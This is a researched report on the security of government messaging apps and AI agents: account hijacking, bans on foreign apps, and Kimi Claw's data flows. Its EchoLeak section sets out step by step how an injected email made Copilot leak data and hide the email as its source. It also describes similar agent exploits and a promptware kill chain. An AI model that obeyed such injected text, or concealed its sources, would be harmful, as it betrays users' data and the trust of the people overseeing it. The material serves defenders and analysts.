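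Hegseth claimed "total exoneration", but the inspector general found that his messages created a risk to the operation and to American pilots, as FactCheck.org's *Pentagon Inspector General Report Not ‘Total Exoneration’ for Hegseth* (2025) points out. With two to four hours' warning, the Houthis could have moved people and equipment out of the way or prepared to counter the aircraft. None of that happened, because the editor did not publish the details until after the strikes.

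Signal's encryption worked throughout, but the group that received the plan included someone who should not have been in it. An app cannot check whether a person is entitled to see a message unless somebody has given it a list of those who are. Hegseth's use of a private phone caused a separate problem, because investigators could not examine the phone without his consent.

### Why officials reach for the wrong app

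Hegseth spent that day in a temporary secure room at his home, with an aide whose job was to connect him to other officials over classified systems. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, he could have used those systems to give the others in the Signal group the same updates. He probably used Signal because it was easier, since everyone was already in the chat.

Other Pentagon staff had more of an excuse for using their own devices. American air force personnel in Romania, who were helping to move arms to Ukraine, sent official information through personal devices and outside messaging apps. The inspector general found that their command had not given them the equipment to do the job on approved systems, or proper guidance on what was classified. When staff began working from home during the pandemic in 2020, some used their own laptops and unauthorised video apps because parts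 of the department were not ready for so many people to work remotely.

A companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), reviews seven such investigations, which had produced 48 recommendations. Of those, 22 were still open in September 2025. The inspector general also recommended that the Pentagon provide its own messaging tools that are easy to use, run on mobile phones and work with foreign partners. The department's chief information officer replied that it already had robust tools, but conceded that they did not fully meet commanders' need to share unclassified messages securely with coalition partners, so an officer may have to either break the rule or leave an ally uninformed.

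The inspector general also asked for a department-wide assessment of how many people use unapproved apps for work. The Pentagon's intelligence office instead offered a smaller risk assessment and two questions in a future survey. So nobody knows how common the practice is, and it would be hard to tell if it declined.

### How spies get into an encrypted account

State hackers rarely need to break the encryption on Signal or WhatsApp, because they can trick users into giving them access. In March 2026 the Dutch intelligence services, MIVD and AIVD, described a global Russian campaign against officials, soldiers and civil servants, and confirmed that its victims included Dutch government employees. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026), the hackers most often pose as a Signal support chatbot and ask the target for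 a verification code or PIN, which lets them take over the account.

The hackers can also use "linked devices", a feature that lets people read their chats on a laptop as well as a phone. It works roughly like this:

1. To add a laptop, the owner scans a QR code with the phone that holds the account. The scan tells the app that the new machine belongs to the same person.
2. An attacker tricks the owner into approving a link to the attacker's machine. Russia-backed hackers were already attempting this in early 2025, as Computer Weekly reported.
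3. The app now treats the attacker's machine as one of the owner's and supplies it with messages it can decrypt.
4. The owner's phone keeps working normally. The attacker can read everything that arrives or goes out in real time, and the victim may not notice for a while, according to heise online's *Spies warn*.

The end-to-end encryption still works, but a spy's computer is now one of the endpoints where messages are decrypted. The attacker can also read every group chat the victim belongs to, so one deceived member can expose all the others, however careful they are.

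On 20 March, the FBI and CISA reported in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) that hackers had compromised thousands of accounts worldwide without breaking the apps or their encryption. Three months later, in *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), the agencies attributed the campaign to officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and to others working for the Russian military services. By then the hackers had begun targeting the recovery keys to users' Signal backups. With a key, they can read the account's entire message history, and they keep that access even if the victim changes phones, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says Russian spies now trick Signal users*. The US government offered up to $10 million for information on members of the two hacking groups involved (Mendes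 (2026), in *US offers $10 million to identify hackers targeting Signal and WhatsApp users*).

Signal users need a recovery key to restore their messages after losing a phone, but this safety feature creates a new risk because anyone else who has the key can restore them too. Green complained that too few WhatsApp users encrypt their backups, but encryption doesn't protect people who give their key to a stranger.

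Spies can sometimes read a group's messages by joining it, without taking over an account. In November 2026 India's Home Ministry cautioned officials about WhatsApp Web, the browser version of the app, after investigators found Pakistan-based intelligence operatives in more than 50 defence-related WhatsApp groups. The operatives had joined with spoofed Indian numbers and kept quiet, according to anonymous official sources in IANS's *Home Ministry flags WhatsApp Web sessions over cyber threats, ‘Pak espionage’* (2026). Like Trump's national security adviser, whoever let them in had mistakenly admitted an outsider to a group chat. Some of the groups had links to commando units and to the state's defence research organisation.

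An official who walks away from an office computer without logging out of WhatsApp Web leaves the account open to the next person who sits down. The ministry told officials to log out after every session and preferably to keep sensitive information out of WhatsApp Web altogether.

An intruder in a group is hard to spot. The Dutch services tell Signal users to look for anyone who appears twice in the member list, because a victim may have lost one account and opened another. An intruder may also change a stolen account's name to "Deleted account" so that people ignore it. Signal notifies the group when a member changes their name but not when someone deletes their account, so the notification reveals the intruder, but few people will remember this while hurrying to answer a message.

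The House's choice of app made no difference to this kind of attack. The Russian hackers single out Signal, which the House recommended. The Dutch services say this is because Signal's good reputation has made it popular inside governments. The House also warned staff about phishing and texts from unknown numbers. Peter Reesink, the head of the Dutch military intelligence service, said officials should not use Signal or WhatsApp for classified, confidential or sensitive information.

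When an official lets a personal agent read their chats, the agent can also read what other people write to them. Those people have no way of knowing that the agent is there, even if they have checked the member list and secured their own phones.

### A messenger of one's own

Some governments have responded by choosing an app themselves. In late December 2021 the Swiss army's headquarters told commanders that troops should use Threema, a Swiss messenger, instead of WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram. The army was worried about the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American technology companies, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss army restricts use of messenger apps* and AP's *Swiss army backs home-grown IM service amid privacy concerns*.

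That worry is still reasonable when messages are encrypted, because a company that can't read them may still know who wrote to whom and when, which can be revealing about an army.

The Swiss rule also covered private phones used during service. It would have had little effect otherwise, since many soldiers are conscripts who bring their own. It is less clear how binding the rule was. Swissinfo described a ban, but an AFP report carried by SecurityWeek said headquarters had "recommended" Threema to everyone. The army offered to pay the small subscription and set no penalty for using other apps. This shows that an army can make an approved app free and easy to install, but the Swiss army does not seem to have published how many soldiers switched, so there is no evidence here that soldiers will use it.

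In November 2023 the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, told ministers and their closest staff to move to French apps, according to Brussels Signal's *Prime Minister Borne tells French Government employees to ditch WhatsApp and Telegram* (2023). Politico reported that she gave them until 8 December to install Olvid, a French commercial messenger, and also allowed Tchap, which the state had built. On 25 July 2025 a later prime minister, François Bayrou, told ministries to deploy Tchap widely. In a note that The Stack quoted, he warned that some supposedly secure commercial services were "under the influence of foreign countries" that might use technical or legal means to read the messages.

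Bayrou's order took effect on 1 September 2025 and covered civil servants in ministerial offices and central administrations, a much larger group than Borne's did (Brussels Signal's *France orders officials to drop foreign messaging apps over cybersecurity fears* (2025)). Tchap reached more than 300,000 monthly users, according to teiss' *French government messaging app Tchap suffers security breach*. By that measure the policy succeeded, since an app with that many users is clearly usable.

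On 7 June 2026, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, detected an intruder who had taken over one official's account on Tchap, the government's messaging app. The intruder used it to read Tchap's public conversations, which are unencrypted and open to every user. The breach affected more than 73,000 officials (teiss, *Over 73k French government workers impacted by instant messaging service breach*). The attacker claimed to have got in by social engineering, or deceiving a person (Paganini, 2026, *France’s Government Messaging App Tchap Got Breached*). Someone then tried to sell or leak what they said were hundreds of thousands of messages and thousands of files (CyberInsider, *French government confirms breach at secure messaging platform Tchap*).

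Tchap addressed the danger Bayrou described, since no foreign court can order the French state to hand over its messages. It was still open to the trick the Dutch had warned about three months earlier. A stolen Tchap account was in one respect more valuable than a stolen Signal account, because the thief could read rooms meant for the whole civil service as well as the victim's own chats and groups.

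But a state that runs its own messenger can watch it for intruders. ANSSI itself noticed the break-in, and every Tchap user then received a reminder that public conversations are not encrypted. The Dutch services, by contrast, had to ask people to check their own groups for duplicate names. Tchap also admits only people with a government email address, which would have made it much harder to add a magazine editor by accident. These are good reasons to prefer Tchap to WhatsApp for routine government business, provided staff understand which rooms are public.

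### Twenty-three out of twenty-four

Officials may break a ban on personal phones when their official phones are worse, as happened at the US Secret Service. Its policy forbids employees to carry personal mobile devices on duty during a protective or investigative assignment, but in June 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that they did so. Of 24 people the auditors interviewed, 23 relied on personal devices for work, including on nearly every foreign assignment, according to Security Management's *Secret Service Personal Mobile Device Use Leaves Operations at Risk, Report Says*.

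Secret Service agents had practical reasons for using their own phones. The issued phones lacked mobile messaging outside the United States, so agents there could not message colleagues or local police. The phones also blocked some websites that agents needed, for instance to research a restaurant where the person they were guarding planned to eat. FedScoop's *Secret Service put protectees, employees at risk with mobile device security blunders* reports that the phones "frequently" lost their connection to the agency's private network. Agents could request a new app through an official portal, but approval and installation could take years.

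Employees filed expense claims for using their own phones abroad, which the auditors took as a sign that the practice was routine and expected. It is difficult to treat the practice as a breach of discipline when employees disclose it in their own claims.

Shortly before a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024, local police sent a picture of the man to a Secret Service employee, who received it on a personal phone because of doubts about the issued one (Lyngaas and Lybrand, in *Bad cybersecurity by Secret Service agents put US officials at risk*). An employee who had obeyed the rule against using personal phones for work might not have received the picture. The rule existed to protect people like Trump, but breaking it probably served him better in this case.

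Still, the auditors had good reason to worry, because someone who hacks a Secret Service agent's personal phone could learn where a protected person is going and where the agent's family lives. The auditors cited a case in which a Mexican drug cartel hired a hacker to follow a senior FBI official in Mexico City, partly through the city's cameras, and used the information to kill potential informants. Nobody has linked an attack to Secret Service agents' use of personal phones.

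Twenty-four interviews are too few to give a reliable rate for an agency that manages about 8,000 mobile devices. The auditors also said the Secret Service delayed their access to its systems by more than 130 days, which kept them from choosing interviewees based on phone use. But the expense claims and the Butler message are consistent with the interviews, and the agency accepted all five recommendations.

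The issued phones were too restricted to work with, and they were not very safe either. They lacked security software that the agency required, according to MeriTalk, and some of their approved apps, including a messaging system, had vulnerabilities. The agency was supposed to wipe phones after foreign trips, but one employee who had made 20 such trips in eight years, some to high-risk countries, said that nobody had ever wiped the phone.

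Jonathan Wackrow, a former Secret Service agent, told Security Management, "Secure tools must be usable tools." The Pentagon's experience in Romania supports him, but a good substitute isn't always enough. Hegseth had one in the room and used Signal anyway. A substitute does make a ban fairer to enforce, because an employer can reasonably punish someone who ignores a working alternative. Without one, it would be absurd to punish a bodyguard for accepting a picture of a gunman.

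A ban without a substitute also leaves the employer less informed. Staff move their work to phones that the employer cannot update, search for records or wipe after a theft, and because they are breaking a rule, they have a reason not to report problems. Slow approval of new tools makes this worse. Meta's Muse had millions of weekly users within weeks of its launch, so if an agency takes years to approve an app, some of its staff will have tried a personal agent on their own phones long before then.

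## Apps and agents whose operator is the worry: TikTok, Copilot, DeepSeek and Kimi Claw

The operator of a hosted agent such as Muse receives whatever the agent reads, without hacking anything. The operator may protect the data poorly, or its government may order it to hand the data over. These worries led American officials to restrict TikTok in 2022, Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and DeepSeek from 2025. All three usually receive much less personal information than Kimi Claw, an agent that the Chinese company Moonshot launched in February 2026.

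### Careless operators

Moonshot appears to have been careless with personal data. In April 2026 its chatbot, Kimi, gave one user another person's CV, including the phone number and work history, according to the OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026). A year earlier, a Chinese state cybersecurity centre had named Kimi among apps that illegally collected personal data, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

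American companies have had similar lapses. The OECD's *Major AI Chatbots Leak User Conversations to Advertising Trackers* (2026) summarises a study reporting that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity passed data from users' conversations to advertising companies. A security researcher told 404 Media that another app, Chat & Ask AI, had left hundreds of millions of private messages exposed (*Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*).

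A company's nationality is therefore a poor guide to how well it guards data. It matters more when a government demands that data.

### TikTok

Congress banned TikTok from federal government devices in December 2022 because lawmakers feared that Beijing could make the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, hand over data on Americans. The ban survived a reorganisation of federal purchasing rules. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*, a notice about the reorganised rules, describes it as a prohibition on the "presence or use" of TikTok on government and contractor information technology. ByteDance has since sold control of TikTok's American business, which weakens the original reason for the ban.

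The best-documented abuse of TikTok data had no known link to the Chinese state. ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that some of its employees had looked up journalists' data while trying to find out who was leaking to them, which shows that a company can have its own reasons to spy on its users.

### Copilot

Catherine Szpindor, the House official who later banned WhatsApp, told staff in March 2024 that her office would remove and block Copilot on all House Windows devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024). She didn't need a new law because her office manages the House's computers.

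In guidance quoted in GZERO Media's *Congress keeps it old school*, she warned of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". The House had no control over where a staffer's text went after it left House systems. Nobody was worried about a foreign government, because Copilot's operator was American. The House had banned the free version of ChatGPT the previous June.

Microsoft replied that it was working on a more secure version for governments. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would start giving staff a version of Copilot with stronger data protections. The block had lasted about a year and a half and ended because a more secure product was available. Microsoft can promise in a contract where it will store the House's data, and the House can enforce that promise. Moonshot could sign the same contract, but it would still be subject to orders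 from the Chinese government.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model became famous in January 2025. Within weeks Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted it, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* required state employees and contractors to delete DeepSeek's apps from government-issued devices by 12 February. It also banned anyone from using the apps on the state's wireless networks, including on private phones connected to office wifi.

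The federal government took longer, and it now has separate rules for different agencies:

- **The Pentagon.** Section 1532 of the defence act passed in December 2025 gave the defence secretary 30 days to require the removal of "covered" AI from the department's systems and devices. The section covers DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. It also binds contractors, and the secretary can grant waivers case by case, for example for research, as WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains.
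- **Intelligence agencies.** Section 6604 orders them to remove DeepSeek from their national security systems, with limited exceptions, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft.
- **Civilian agencies.** The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. The order carries the date 24 July 2026, but the department published it only on 20 October.

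DHS used a 2018 supply-chain security law under which a federal council reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, while the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence decide for their own agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

The DHS order covers other companies' products if they contain DeepSeek's technology. It does not cover national security systems, and agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It also does not apply to private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026). A civil servant can still paste a draft into DeepSeek at home without breaking this order.

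The DHS order names no Chinese AI company other than DeepSeek, according to Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. A Pentagon employee who put Kimi Claw on an office laptop would probably violate section 1532, but the DHS order would not stop an Agriculture Department employee from doing the same.

### How Kimi Claw works

Moonshot, a Beijing company backed by Alibaba, built Kimi Claw from OpenClaw, a free AI agent program created by an Austrian developer. Installing OpenClaw usually takes some technical skill. Moonshot runs it on its own servers, so anyone can start an agent with one click in a browser tab and leave it running.

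*Kimi Claw*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, says that a second option, "Bring Your Own Claw", most needs investigating. This option lets people who already run OpenClaw on their own computer connect that agent to Moonshot, whose model then directs it. The agent may have broad access to their files and apps.

Such an owner might think that the data stays at home, because the agent does. Suppose he asks it to find the latest draft of a contract:

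1. OpenClaw, on his laptop, sends the request to Moonshot's model, along with a list of the tools it can use.
2. The model replies with an instruction to search the documents folder.
3. OpenClaw runs the search and sends the results to Moonshot, because the model needs them to choose the next step.
4. The model asks to read the three most likely files, and OpenClaw sends their text.

The owner gets his contract, and Moonshot gets the names of the files in the search results and the full text of three of them, two of which he wasn't looking for. Any agent that relies on a model hosted elsewhere works roughly this way, whichever country the model is in.

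### What Chinese law allows

IAPS cites Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. *Red Lines*, a report by Remler (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, quotes the law as obliging all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". Remler, a former State Department adviser, adds that a separate cybersecurity law requires cooperation with the security services. In his view, no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse.

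The privacy policy for Moonshot's Kimi website names a Singaporean firm as the provider and never mentions China. IAPS calls this misleading and argues that Chinese law also reaches the subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Even if a court disagreed, the policy would still let the firm share users' information with its corporate affiliates for "internal administration", which it does not define. The firm can also keep personal information for as long as it needs to "comply with legal and regulatory obligations".

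With these clauses, the policy would do little to stop Moonshot from handing over data if Beijing asked for it. Many companies have similar clauses, and their presence is not evidence that Moonshot gives anything to the state.

### What IAPS documents and what it infers

The memo warns of several harms, and the evidence for them varies a lot. (A skill is an add-on that gives an agent instructions or code for a new task.)

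| Harm | Basis in the memo |
|---|---|
| People uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to OpenClaw's marketplace | Documented by security researchers |
| Hidden instructions in a message can make an agent give up passwords | Documented by security researchers |
| One malicious link could let an attacker run commands on an OpenClaw user's computer | Documented by security researchers |
| Chinese authorities obtain the data of Kimi Claw's users | Inferred from Chinese law and the privacy policy |
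| China uses the data for influence campaigns or industrial espionage | Inferred from the agent's reach |
| Users come to depend on the service, so a later ban provokes a backlash | Inferred from low prices and the TikTok case |

The documented harms come from OpenClaw, and an American company hosting the same software would face them too. Everything in the table that depends on Moonshot being Chinese is an inference. IAPS mostly words it that way, writing that Moonshot "could well be required" to provide data. IAPS also leaves open where Kimi Claw's data goes, and its memo's first recommendation is for American agencies to investigate this.

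### Why an agent is worse than a video app

IAPS makes a strong case that agents like Kimi Claw, if widely adopted, could be a bigger national security risk than TikTok. If the trade ministry adviser whose agent gave away her itinerary watches TikTok, its operator learns what she likes and perhaps roughly where she is. If she uses DeepSeek's chatbot, the company gets whatever she types or uploads. That could be serious if it includes a negotiating brief, but she would have to select the brief and paste it in herself.

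Once Kimi Claw is connected to her mailbox, it reads her mail as it works without her choosing which messages to share, and that includes mail from colleagues who have never heard of Moonshot. It could collect the brief just because somebody sent it to her. The operator also supplies the model that decides what the agent does next, so a government that controlled the operator could in principle have the agent look for particular documents. A video app has no comparable way to search her mail.

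Defences against prompt injection don't help here either, because an agent that ignores every stranger's email and asks before sending anything still passes its operator the mail it reads.

Antivirus software may be a closer precedent than TikTok. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 essay by Remler in Just Security, describes the department's two concerns: the software had privileged access to users' systems, and Russian law obliged Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services. The department considered that risk unacceptable however well the product worked. Both concerns apply to Kimi Claw if its user grants it broad access, which an agent needs to be useful.

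### Has anyone shown that it happens?

There seems to be no public proof that Moonshot or DeepSeek has given an American user's data to Chinese intelligence. Despite its blunt title, the DHS order says only that prompts typed into DeepSeek "may result in the transfer of sensitive data", and that this data "could produce actionable intelligence". An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but offered no evidence that outsiders could check.

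China's foreign ministry responded to the DHS order by saying it opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security", according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Governments do sometimes use security as an excuse to protect their own companies, and the United States is competing with China in AI.

Still, we would expect no public evidence of this kind of spying whether or not it was happening. An outsider who redirects the adviser's agent leaves a strange email in her sent folder, but if an intelligence officer copies her mail from the operator's server, nothing changes on her phone, and the operator may not be allowed to tell her. Some evidence may also be secret. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China attached a classified annex to their joint report on Chinese AI models in November.

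The same report cites Huawei as a reason not to wait. Another House committee warned about the company's telecoms equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. IAPS fears a similar dependence on Kimi, whose model cost about an eighth as much as a leading American one when the memo appeared.

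For government devices, the operator's possible access is reason enough for a ban. An agency loses very little by avoiding Kimi Claw, because it can use another agent. The general public would lose far more from a ban, which should require better evidence. Remler, who favours restrictions, also thinks Washington should publish tests of Chinese models first, because a ban without published evidence "looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments".

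### American agents in foreign ministries

A French or Swiss official could make almost the same complaint about Meta's Muse. That complaint led the Swiss army to choose a Swiss messenger. Johnson notes that some of the privacy concerns in the DHS order could also apply to American models. China has restricted the foreign-made OpenClaw in its state offices.

An American company can fight a government order in court and criticise it in public, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone. If Remler is right, a Chinese company can do neither. But American courts mainly protect people in America, so a French negotiator preparing for trade talks with Washington can't count on them to keep her brief from the American negotiators.

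The Chinese government appears to have this worry about its own companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been routing sensitive user data to Claude. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator then began investigating both companies. Anthropic competes with them and has accused them of copying its models, so it is not a neutral source. If the allegation is true, some people who chose a Chinese chatbot were sending their data to an American company without knowing it. An official who checks where an operator is based may still not know who receives the data.

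### Running the model on other machines

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of many of their models, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without the developer. Remler accepts that when a company runs such a model entirely on American hardware, no data flows to China.

Airbnb told the House committees that it already runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The committees agreed that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

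The DHS order bans products built with DeepSeek's technology even if an American company runs the model in Virginia, where DHS's concerns about servers in China don't apply. DHS also objects to the models themselves, which it says "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". But an agency may not know that a product it uses contains a DeepSeek model. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

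An individual official would find it harder than Airbnb to run a model privately. The most capable open models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so he would probably need to use a smaller model or rent a server. If he rents a server, the company that owns it becomes the operator he has to trust. Large hosting companies may also have ties to the developer. The licence for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, requires big firms to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they sell access to the model. Remler warns that customers might never see the terms.

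Running a model locally also doesn't stop an agent from following strangers' instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, according to Remler's *Red Lines*. The software around the model matters too. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, including Kimi Claw, and argue that giving a model tools creates risks that tests of the model alone cannot explain. An official who switches from Kimi Claw to a downloaded DeepSeek model no longer sends his mail to Beijing, but he may make it easier for a stranger to steal that mail by emailing malicious instructions to his agent.

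## EchoLeak: how one email could make an office assistant leak data

Even an official who avoids Chinese models and unapproved apps can be exposed to this kind of theft. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft builds into Word, Outlook and Teams. An outsider could obtain confidential material from an employer's files by sending an employee one email. The attack was zero-click, meaning it worked without the victim opening or approving anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it before Aim published the details, and there is no known victim.

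### What Copilot could reach

When an employee asks Copilot a question about their work, it searches their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then gives the question and the most relevant passages to a language model. Copilot can search only what that employee is allowed to open.

This gave Copilot access to private data and exposure to strangers' emails, two of the three conditions for theft by prompt injection. But Copilot had no obvious way to send data out. It could not send email on its own, only employees could use it, and Microsoft's software removed outside links from its answers. Aim's researchers had to search for a way to get data out, whereas a personal agent such as Muse has several from the start.

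### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives Aim's own account of the attack, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse it step by step. In outline:

1. The attacker sends an email that reads like ordinary office instructions to a human colleague. It never mentions AI, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
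2. The email waits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about a related subject. The researchers covered several everyday office topics in one long email, so that many different questions would bring it up.
3. Copilot gives the model the email along with the internal documents it found for the same question. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in front of it and writes that information into a web address.
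4. Copilot's answer includes the address as the location of a picture. Microsoft's software should have removed it, but did not recognise a less common way of writing links.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the picture, which sends the whole address, including the secret, over the internet. The browser would accept pictures only from approved sites. One of those was a Teams service that fetched pages from elsewhere on request, and it passed the secret on to the attacker's server.

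At most, the employee would have seen a broken picture in Copilot's answer. Copilot normally names the documents it has used, but it followed an instruction in the email not to mention the email.

The employee didn't have to click on anything, but did have to use Copilot. Someone who never asked it a question was safe.

The attacker also couldn't take the whole mailbox at once. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, which means the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched and a few details such as the user's name. So what the attacker could steal depended on what the employee asked Copilot. He might have received part of the trade ministry adviser's brief if she had used Copilot to prepare for a negotiation, but probably not if she had only asked about annual leave.

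### Why four safeguards failed

Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack and, according to Aim co-founder Adir Gruss, had tried to block it at multiple points (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

The prompt-injection filter was a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. It had the hardest task because a request to gather some project files is normal in an office email. This request was malicious because an outsider had written it and a machine would act on it, but neither fact is clear from the wording. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks for training such a filter.

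The link remover and the list of approved picture sites were fixed rules that didn't depend on a model's guesses, but they failed because they had gaps. The remover caught links written in the usual way but missed other formats. The list had more than two dozen entries, and at least one of those sites would relay a request to any site on the internet. The last safeguard, Copilot naming its sources, was the weakest because the attacker could turn it off by asking.

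Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no customer setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. A ministry that managed every laptop and trained its staff well would have been as exposed as a careless one, unless it had blocked Copilot altogether. The US House still had its block in place at the time, which probably protected it even though its officials didn't know about the flaw.

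### Five months to a fix

Aim's researchers examined Copilot for about three months before they found the flaw, which they reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May and finished the repair that month. Aim published on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side", and that the repair took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

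Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix it for every customer at once without anyone installing anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips the troublesome links and embedded pictures from outside content before Copilot reads it. The patches reportedly also added ways to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Like most earlier fixes for prompt injection, these changes mostly block ways for data to get out or keep outsiders' text away from the model.

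Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim knew of none. Microsoft has an obvious interest in this being true, but it was also well placed to check, because the attack needed a strangely worded email in a customer's mailbox and a request through a Microsoft service, both of which could leave traces. Its denial is therefore more credible than an operator's denial would be if the operator had copied data from its own servers. Still, a published search of the logs would be stronger evidence than a lack of known victims.

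The official severity scores measure how much harm a flaw could do, rather than how much it has done. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5. In both records, an attacker needed no account and no help from the user.

### Relatives of EchoLeak

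Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection, and say people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. It was real in that it worked on a product companies were using. But Willison (2025), in *11th June 2025*, describes it as an extended variant of leaks already known from other products.

One of those products was Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 that let a phishing email make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim's researchers had a version of the attack that needed no click.

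Researchers have since found similar flaws elsewhere:

- ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and can read a connected Gmail account. An email with invisible text could make it look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* an employer watching its own computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.
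- GeminiJack, from December 2025, affected Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker only had to share a document or calendar invitation with the victim.
- ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, an agent made by the business software company Salesforce. Its list of approved websites included one whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy the name for $5 and receive customer data there.

In 2026 Microsoft disclosed *CVE-2026-42824*, another flaw that let an outsider extract information from Copilot over a network. Microsoft described the flaw in one sentence and said that it had fully dealt with the problem and that customers didn't need to do anything. It also listed two more flaws through which Copilot could reveal information, *CVE-2026-26129* and *CVE-2026-26164*. These notices show that Copilot had leaked again under test or attack, but they don't describe what kind of message a security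 officer should look for in old mail.

### The kill chain

Military planners call the sequence of steps in an attack a "kill chain". Computer security specialists borrowed the term because a defender can stop an intrusion by blocking any necessary step. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) apply it to prompt injection. They argue that injected text now behaves like malicious software, which they call promptware, and they divide an attack into seven stages.

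| Stage | What happens | In EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text reaches the model | Through an email |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions should prevent | Copilot mixes the email with internal data |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model find out what it can reach | Absent |
| Persistence | The text survives to act again in a later session | The email stays in the mailbox |
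| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders to the compromised system | Absent |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs, devices or people | Absent |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets what he came for | Data leaves through a picture request |

By this count EchoLeak had four stages, though two of them, privilege escalation and persistence, are debatable. Brodt and colleagues define privilege escalation as jailbreaking, but the email did not bypass the model's safety training. Persistence here means only that nobody had deleted the email.

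The paper examines 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 after that. No attack had more than five. These were prominent cases, mostly demonstrations by researchers, so the figures don't measure how often criminals or spies carry out such attacks. Part of the rise must also come from changes in the products, since an attacker in early 2023 couldn't plant instructions in long-term memory if the chatbot had none.

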